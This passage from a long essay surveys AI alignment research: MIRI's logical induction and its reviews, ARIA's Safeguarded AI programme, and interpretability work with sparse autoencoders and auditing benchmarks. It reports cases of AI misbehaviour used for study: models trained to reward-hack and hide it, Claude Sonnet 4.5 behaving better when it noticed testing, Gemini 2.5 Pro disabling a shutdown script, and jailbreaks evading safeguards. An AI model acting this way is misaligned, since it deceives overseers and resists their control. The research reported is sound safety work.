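This trader *exploits* the market, meaning that the value of its holdings, over all days and all "worlds", never falls below some fixed minimum but has no upper limit. A world is any way of marking statements true or false that agrees, by simple logic, with the theorems proved so far. The *logical induction criterion* is that no permitted trader can exploit the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

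Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B has a proof. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, the trader knows that at least one set of shares is worth $10. To stop traders from doing this repeatedly, the reasoner has to raise the two prices until they total at least a dollar, even though it never learns which statement is true.

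The main theorem is that a computer program can meet the criterion. The program goes through a list of all the permitted traders, including more of them each day. It gives each one a budget to cap its losses, and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It combines their trades into those of one giant trader, then searches for prices at which the giant trader can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. If any single trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, so these prices prevent every permitted trader from exploiting it.

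Such prices always exist because the rules make traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, the statement "my price is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at every price. But a trader who has to switch gradually will neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

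Many sensible properties follow from this one criterion. For example, every price must eventually settle. If a price kept dropping below 40 cents and then rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time at limited risk. Similar arguments show that the prices obey the laws of probability in the long run, that the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7", provided the digits are hard to predict, and that it can learn to recognise a family of theorems well before anyone proves them. Philosophers and logicians had been listing properties like these since at least 1950, and deriving so many of them from one definition was a real advance.

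### Why it was no use on real systems

Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and has no way of choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees mostly concern the very long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is.

This last problem affects every logical inductor. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any price below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price would always stay above that level. One could then find out whether a statement has a proof by searching for the proof while also searching for a day when the statement's price was too low for a theorem by then. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement stays some distance below a dollar in the long run. But logicians have shown that no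 program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof, so there is no general way to tell whether a price on day one million deserves trust yet.

A trained neural network is also very different from a market, since it has no list of statements with prices attached. No one seems to have applied the theory to a network, which would require showing that the network behaves roughly like a logical inductor, or measuring how far it falls short, and then using this to make the network safer.

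### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, an American funder, tried to judge MIRI's research in 2016. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, including logical induction, which was then unpublished. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from its own technical advisers and eight outside academics, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

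The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper on programs that reason about themselves. The advisers thought the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

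Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000, and acknowledged its own uncertainty. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the research had made progress. That may well have been true, but it meant that a poor review would be only weak evidence against the research.

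Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. The funder was still sceptical on balance because of the advisers' arguments. The review showed that MIRI could do good mathematics, which had been in doubt, but it was much weaker evidence that the mathematics would make AI safer. The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up well, as trained networks already do a growing share of AI research after only ten of the 20 years.

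### From theory to policy

By the time of the second grant, MIRI was moving most of its effort to a largely private programme, begun in 2017, to find new foundations for building AI that would not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports Soares's conclusion that the programme had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

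Time pressure was part of the reason for giving up. Soares argued that if work is going too slowly to affect the first very capable AI systems, researchers are better off switching to something that has a chance. Giving up was a sensible response to the evidence, but it came after three years in which MIRI's annual spending grew from roughly $2 million to more than $7 million.

The verdict applied to the 2017 programme, not to agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. MIRI's two favourite public results in 2020 were theoretical. Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* deals with reasoners whose list of possible explanations may not include the true one. Roughly, such a reasoner keeps a whole set of probability estimates and plans for the worst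 of them.

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a team member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (posted as abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had not yet found funding to continue.

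Since then, the theory has depended largely on independent researchers. In 2025 and 2026, a British programme on formal guarantees also created some demand for closely related mathematics, because it needs ways to reason when reliable probabilities are unavailable.

### Was this Cyc again?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who had worked on and off around machine learning since the 1990s, thought MIRI's papers of the 2010s repeated Cyc's mistake of assuming that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly readable. Pictures and sounds reach a computer as huge arrays of numbers, and every program that interprets them well contains more large arrays that nobody can read. The commenter did credit MIRI with proving that some approaches would never work.

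Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had long criticised Cyc and similar systems and was attempting something different. The reader said that hoping for an elegant theory based on probability might be a mistake, but a different one. The original commenter accepted the correction but still thought the work seemed off, because probabilistic methods also become unreadable once the subject gets complicated.

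The reply is right about the mathematics. A logical inductor contains no hand-written knowledge. It learns by letting a growing number of strategies compete, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that it strongly resembles popular machine-learning methods that combine many predictors. Theory also cost far less than typing in 30 million assertions. But the commenter has a good point about the return path. The theory would be most useful if advanced AI were built from parts that people understood, but developers trained neural networks instead. MIRI's trouble was more like that of Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose engineers had good answers about a kind of machine that the rest of the field lost interest in building.

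A further difficulty, according to Soares, is that alignment researchers' efforts do not seem to add up. Talented new researchers with their own vision usually set off in a new direction. He sees no overlap between the research of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy, although Appel seems to have speeded up Kosoy's work. In his toy example, each approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so adding people brings the answer no closer. He admits that real approaches would take different lengths of time, which helps a little.

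How much time researchers save by trying approaches in parallel depends on how widely the times vary. Suppose each approach would take between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher would need 30 years on average. If ten researchers started ten approaches together, the quickest would take about 22 years on average, and with a hundred it would take just over 20.

Soares thinks this is how new fields often grow, but it limits what a funder can buy. Extra money raises the chance that somebody is on a workable path, but it doesn't make success come much sooner. Agent foundations researchers can't divide their work as Mathlib's volunteers did, because they are still looking for the right definitions. The volunteers already shared definitions and had a checker to verify each piece.

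### Guarantees for a particular system

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something closer to engineering. Developers may train an AI system in any way they like, and need not understand how it works inside. But the system, or each output it proposes, has to pass a mathematical check, which requires three things:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
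- A *specification* states exactly which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

Suppose a controller manages a water tank that holds 100 units. In the world model, 0 to 8 units flow in each hour, and the controller can release up to 10. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The controller releases 10 units in any hour that starts with more than 90 in the tank. If the hour starts at 90 or less, the level can reach 98 at most. If it starts between 90 and 100, the level at the end is at most 100 + 8 − 10, which is also 98. This shows that the tank never overflows, and testing could not have shown it as conclusively.

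Then a storm adds 25 units to a tank that started the hour at 90. The tank overflows despite the correct proof, because the proof relied on a wrong world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The authors cite work on this danger by a group including Evan Hubinger, who was a MIRI researcher in 2020. This gives some support to Manheim's view that theorists can identify problems early, even if their theorems go unused.

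The same paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers could check their theory against many real bridges, and everyone agreed on what a collapse was. "Harmful advice" from a chatbot is much harder to define, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking compliance would then require finding out what the chatbot believes.

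### Does the world model repeat Cyc's difficulty?

A world model for a power grid can leave out nearly everything Cyc tried to include. It needs only enough detail to express the specification and predict whether the system will meet it. A model for a general-purpose assistant has to cover people, the economy and much of everyday life, which is very close to Cyc's original task. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

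| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | Machine-made models of cause and effect, tested against models that scientists have written |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have checked in full |
| 4 | Models that come with a proof that they fit the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

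They argue that AI can now solve the labour problem by writing the models. A language model can turn knowledge into short programs that describe what causes what and how likely each result is, and people can read and correct these programs. People can also check a world model's predictions against measurements, a test that Cyc's builders usually lacked for a new rule. For a well-defined industrial system, these big improvements probably remove most of the difficulty Cyc faced.

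AI removes less of the work of building models when people are part of the system. One team in the British programme wanted to apply the method to drug supply chains, and it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to learn how those supply chains operate. An AI could have written the resulting models quickly, but some of the knowledge still had to come from people. Somebody also has to check what the AI writes. Lenat's staff were still checking every new entry by hand after almost 40 years, and auditing a model may take a year even if an AI generates it in an hour.

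Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest allowing for a range of possible actions by each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. They cite Kosoy's mathematics as one way to do this. The range is hard to choose. If the tank's model allowed inflow of any size, no controller could pass. If it allowed only 8 units, the controller would pass, but the storm would still flood the tank.

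They have three replies to the more general objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong on any day, a proof that covers a year holds with a probability of at least 0.999^365, or about 69%. The model therefore has to be very reliable before the guarantee is worth much.

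Another reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But reliable planning doesn't seem to require models accurate enough for a guarantee. The AI only has to predict what happens along one path, and it can choose an easy one, while a guarantee has to cover every path that matters. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read.

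Finally, the authors point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful, because engineers who had seen the figure of 8 units could have asked about storms. But that doesn't show that writing everything down is worth the effort.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is paying for the largest test of these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The programme has changed a great deal since it began.

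| Part | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Build software for writing models, specifications and proofs | A larger open-source toolkit for fleets of AI agents |
| Machine learning | Pay one new team £18 million to develop AI that can use the tools | Cancelled in November 2025, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications | Show that AI can run physical systems with guarantees, in two phases | Second phase cancelled, and eight cybersecurity projects funded |
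| Wider aim | Build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper" | Make society more resilient as AI spreads |

DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the £18 million funding call in June 2025. Five months later, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped it. Every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues he would probably select nobody. One of them suggested stopping the competition immediately, which had not occurred to him, and the chief executive agreed.

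Japan's planners kept building special processors for years after others had shown that ordinary ones might be enough. ARIA noticed a similar change in its baseline and redirected the money before spending it. In early 2026 it also dropped the second phase of work on physical systems, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

The change in the wider aim matters more for alignment. In April 2025 ARIA still described the goal as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to have AI agents produce software and control systems that come with proofs. These could protect power grids and phones from attack, including attacks by AI, but the proofs do not cover the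 agents themselves. Ammann says the agents' usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The new plan therefore partly depends on alignment, which the original plan was meant to help with.

The tools are an ambitious bet. ARIA wants a common mathematical language in which people can combine many kinds of model, including those with random events and those with unknown probabilities. Ammann calls the foundation of this language a "meta-ontology", and compares the highest ambition for it with the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases. ICOT also put one general language between its applications and its machines, and found that it suited the machines better than the applications. ARIA has a better chance of noticing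 such a problem, because its cybersecurity teams should find out early whether the tools help, and users can compare the results with existing methods. But Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends, so nobody can test them by 2027.

### What cheap proofs change

The AI-written proofs of 2026 look useful for anyone who wants guarantees, but how much time they save depends on how much of the work is proof. Suppose it takes 100 days to verify a piece of software, and 80 of them go on the proof. If AI could do the proof instantly, the job would take 20 days, a fifth of the time. Now suppose a team wants a guarantee for an AI that advises on public health, and spends 70 days on the world model, 20 on the specification and 10 on the proof. Instant proofs would shorten that job by only a tenth.

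Ordinary software is often like the first example. An earlier DARPA programme showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But verifying larger systems took disproportionately more effort, so proofs were scarce and few people used the method widely. Programmers can often state exactly what an encryption routine should do, so ARIA's move to cybersecurity makes good sense.

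Nobody has yet written a satisfactory formal statement that a general AI assistant will not harm people, or a world model in which to test one, so there is nothing for the provers to prove. Ammann expects that as proof gets easier, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme is developing better ways for people to write and audit these, which probably addresses the main obstacle more directly than faster proof does.

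Faster proofs could also help agent foundations by letting researchers discard bad definitions much sooner. *Logical Induction* runs to more than 120 pages, about half of them proofs. With today's AI, a theorist could propose a new criterion in the morning and perhaps know by the evening which properties follow from it and which contradict it. This might cut Soares's imaginary 30 years to five.

Researchers would still need to find out whether a good definition helps them understand the models that companies train. They could start by testing a simple prediction. In a logical inductor, the probabilities of a statement and its negation get closer to summing to 1 as the inductor runs for longer. Someone could ask a language model for both probabilities on thousands of unproved statements, and measure whether the sums get closer to 1 as the model reasons for longer. If they did, that alone would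 be weak evidence for the theory, because almost any account of learning predicts it. The theory would have to correctly predict something about the model that simpler accounts get wrong.

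## Interpretability: understanding first or useful results first?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the neural networks that companies train, so they avoid the theorists' problem of not knowing how their definitions apply to a real network. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder because training produced the calculations and nobody designed them.

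Interpretability research was originally meant to pay off in three steps. Researchers would find the meaningful parts of a network, work out how the parts combine, and use this understanding to detect or repair dangerous aims in a model. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described this research as laying a foundation. It identified the main obstacle to the first step as *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons (its basic units, each of which produces one number) packs several unrelated concepts into the same neuron. For example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If networks work like this, researchers can't understand them neuron by neuron and first need a tool to separate the concepts.

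### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool that many of them bet on was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few ingredients, called *features*. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations x at one layer.
2. Have the autoencoder compute a strength f for every feature, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero.
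3. Give each feature a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as x. Multiply each direction by its feature's strength and add up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.
4. Adjust all the weights, constants and directions to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, weighted by λ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions long and the strengths tiny.

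Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and for some word they are (3, 4). The autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 1.

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

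Two of these reconstructions are perfect, but the one that needs a single feature has a lower penalty. If C is strongest in recipes, researchers might call it a cookery feature. The last row does best, although its reconstruction is slightly wrong, because understating every strength lowers the penalty. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presents a version designed to reduce distortions of this kind.

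Real autoencoders are far larger, and one of Google DeepMind's had about 131,000 features for a single layer. Nobody has a list of the true features to check against, so researchers mostly measured progress by how small the error was for a given number of active features. They also had a language model describe each feature and then predict, from the description, how strongly the feature would respond to new text.

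An autoencoder can score well on these measures without being much use. For example, most of its features might each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable ones do nearly all the reconstruction. The average feature would then be very easy to describe, but nobody could follow what the autoencoder was doing with most texts. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and later thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could make models readable.

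### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried autoencoders on a *downstream task*, a task outside the tool itself that can be used to measure how useful the tool is. They reasoned that autoencoders should make something new possible now if they were going to help with ambitious goals later.

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful. Some users disguise such requests with a *jailbreak*, wording that tricks a model into ignoring its rules. Other prompts look harmful but aren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding sentence.

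The baseline was a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activations and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe can use every number, so it might rely on coincidental patterns in the training examples.

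They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless twists that the detectors had not seen. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

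The probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using one feature was much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, it was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

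This is good evidence about one concept in one small model. The test favoured the baseline, which scored 0.999 and left no room for a noticeable improvement. The autoencoder also helped the probe. While looking at the autoencoder's features, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and fixed this before the final comparison. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

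Smith and colleagues couldn't say why the features did worse. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to find. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should do better on this test. They still decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority. This test alone would not have persuaded them, but other teams had found similar results, and the few successes against proper baselines were mostly in rather contrived settings. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where autoencoders helped.

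### Other comparisons with simple methods

One of those other projects was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, which compared probes with and without autoencoder features on a wide variety of datasets. The features helped only occasionally, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong and possibly when there were few examples. To test whether autoencoders would still be a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, the researchers added them to a procedure that combined several methods, but this did not consistently improve the result. Two of the Google DeepMind researchers were co-authors, so this was not a fully independent check.

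The team wanted autoencoders to outperform other methods, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results". Each time, the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong rival method. For instance, autoencoder features seemed good at exposing mistakes in a dataset, but the team could find the same mistakes by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

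Some datasets were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. On one, every score in a set of results was above 0.99, while on another the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.86. An average over many datasets is therefore weaker evidence about the hard cases than one might expect from the number of datasets.

*AxBench* (2025) tested *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. A researcher picks a concept, such as volcanoes, and steers the model towards it as it answers an unrelated question. Graders rate how well the response brings in the concept and how good it is overall, since a response that only repeats "volcano" doesn't answer the question. The simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt, beat the autoencoders.

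That result is fair for getting a model to talk about a topic such as volcanoes. It matters less for safety, where steering is often meant to change something a model won't change on request. A May reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that autoencoders can beat simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings with topics from several Stack Exchange forums, and tests two layers of a Gemma model. The ranking therefore seems to depend partly on the concepts and the setup, but an advantage that appears only in some setups is much smaller than the field had hoped for.

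Because nobody knows the true features in real activations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features. Real activations may be easier or harder than this data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can train successfully and still miss most of the features in its data.

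### Searching for a hidden objective

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect concepts that a researcher has already thought of. Defenders of autoencoders say the method's main strength is finding concepts that researchers didn't expect. Google DeepMind's team agrees that autoencoders are useful for this, and cites a feature that responds to people and things the model has learned facts about.

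In 2025 a group at Anthropic tested this kind of discovery with an *auditing game*. The group trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this secret. Some of the flaws were made up, such as higher scores for film recommendations or needless decimal places. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

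Three of the four teams found the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. The success can't be credited to interpretability alone, because the three teams could also search the training data, a small part of which described the flaws quite openly. Google DeepMind's team points out that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

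People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the company later gave the same challenge to AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42% of the time. Both interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the developers had used the same game while improving the agents, so the figures may be too high.

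Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the deceptive model on Llama 3.3 70B, which outsiders can download. Attempts to talk it into confessing almost always failed. But one feature in an existing autoencoder responded when the model recommended a film, added pointless decimals or told someone to vote, and when it read training documents that described the flaws. The feature also responded to chemistry. The researchers already knew what to look for, and weren't sure the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

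Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this so far in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent could talk to each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
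| None | 35.5% |
| Second AI that writes varied openings for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Second AI that writes prompts for simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Second AI that writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looked inside the model. The tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models trained not to confess, mostly through methods other than autoencoders, which gave little benefit on any type of model. None of the tools made much difference on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from examples and had the strongest training against confessing.

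This counts against the claim that autoencoders are good at discovery, which the earlier tests had barely addressed. It isn't conclusive, because the agent used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and saw features from only 50 standard prompts. The researchers also found that the agent could fail to make good use of the right evidence even when a tool found it. A skilled person might do better, but that would have to be shown too.

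### Use on released models

Interpretability has nevertheless become part of how Anthropic assesses its models, starting with a problem that ordinary tests could not handle. In 2025, the rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become better at noticing when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team used the difference between the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts as a direction for awareness of testing. When they subtracted that direction while the model worked, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

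This is probably the clearest case of interpretability researchers fixing something important that had broken. But it used almost none of the infrastructure they had been building, since autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. The 8% is also somewhat doubtful, because the direction might have contained ideas about misbehaviour as well as testing. Google DeepMind's team considers this unlikely but worth checking.

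In 2026 Anthropic used autoencoder features, among other methods, to assess Claude Opus 4.6. That April, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and investigators could estimate which features had influenced what the model did. The assessors found the features worth consulting, but Anthropic did not run a second assessment without the tool, so we don't know how much they would have missed without it.

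The Opus 4.6 assessment also tried a newer method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of activations into an English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. During the assessment, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was in a test but did not say so. In an auditing benchmark, agents with this tool beat those without it and could succeed without seeing the training data, which answers part of the objection to the earlier game.

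The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they can be wrong. Training rewards a description for allowing a good reconstruction, whether or not it is true, so fluent text may include things the model never represented. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, makes this point about using the method to monitor a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, and anyone relying on the tool would probably have to do the same.

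### Who used the shared tools?

Interpretability tools have spread well beyond the teams that made them. AxBench used Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B. AuditBench and the project that copied Anthropic's deceptive model both used Goodfire's autoencoders, though neither helped make them.

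Outsiders have improved shared tools as well as used them. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Other researchers then made it more faithful in the early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a third version that includes this improvement, with free code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can inspect models' internals. A shared archive can grow this way even if no single tool in it lasts long.

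Much of the outside work with autoencoders tested them, and they often did badly. Releasing them was still worthwhile because it made those tests possible. Outsiders could rarely test Cyc, but within about a year of Gemma Scope's release, several groups had compared its autoencoders with simpler methods. AuditBench may now do for auditing what CASP did for protein prediction, though its answers are public and some of its makers also develop auditing tools. Google DeepMind has also kept supplying tools, announcing Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, three weeks after explaining why it had turned away from autoencoder research.

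### Do networks need untangling?

Autoencoders were meant to solve superposition, but Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, one of the people who first described it, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons can be read directly. Cammarata helped find the original example, a car detector that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, but now says that nothing later in the network reads the car back out of those neurons, and that the car was therefore never hidden there.

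In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a modern model, is that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and about another 7% have two related functions. This estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Many functions that seem unrelated developed from the main one. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

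These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work during talks with Goodfire. His interest is some evidence that the work could attract funding, but not that it is correct.

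*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides better evidence, from tests of plain neurons on safety tasks in November. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

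If these results hold up, autoencoders are harder to justify, because they have to outperform neurons as well as the linear probe. Neurons are already part of the model, so their F is close to zero. Shlegeris had worried that an elegant new theory might make today's practical techniques redundant, but here the simplest method, which the field had given up on, might make autoencoders redundant. Researchers had some reason to give up on neurons at the time. Neurons have become more useful since then, partly because changes to network design happened to make them easier to read, and partly because there are better tools for studying them, including AI agents that can examine huge numbers of neurons.

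### What Nanda and Gao disagree about

Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team, and his colleagues drew a general lesson from their year of work on autoencoders. Their *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable version of that problem on today's models. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first. They may follow their curiosity for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), but should then find a task to confirm what they think they have learned.

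In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, without looking at its internals, and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutting down came first, it always complied.

Four days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs, each of which gives only a small and perhaps misleading clue. Full understanding is more like a proper debugger, which shows the programmer what is happening, including mistakes they hadn't thought to look for. Gao also expects very capable AI to differ a lot from current models. If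 people know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of seeing when it is about to fail.

Gao agrees that a field needs measurable results, and thinks ambitious work already has them. One test is to explain what a feature responds to, replace its activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and check whether the model still performs as well. Another is to disable everything outside the supposed mechanism for a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers are using weaker versions and gradually making them harder.

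He also points to progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a mechanism containing more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, so the mechanism had over 1,500 in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours Gao's team, because they trained new models designed to be simple inside, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

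| Question | Nanda and colleagues | Gao |
|---|---|---|
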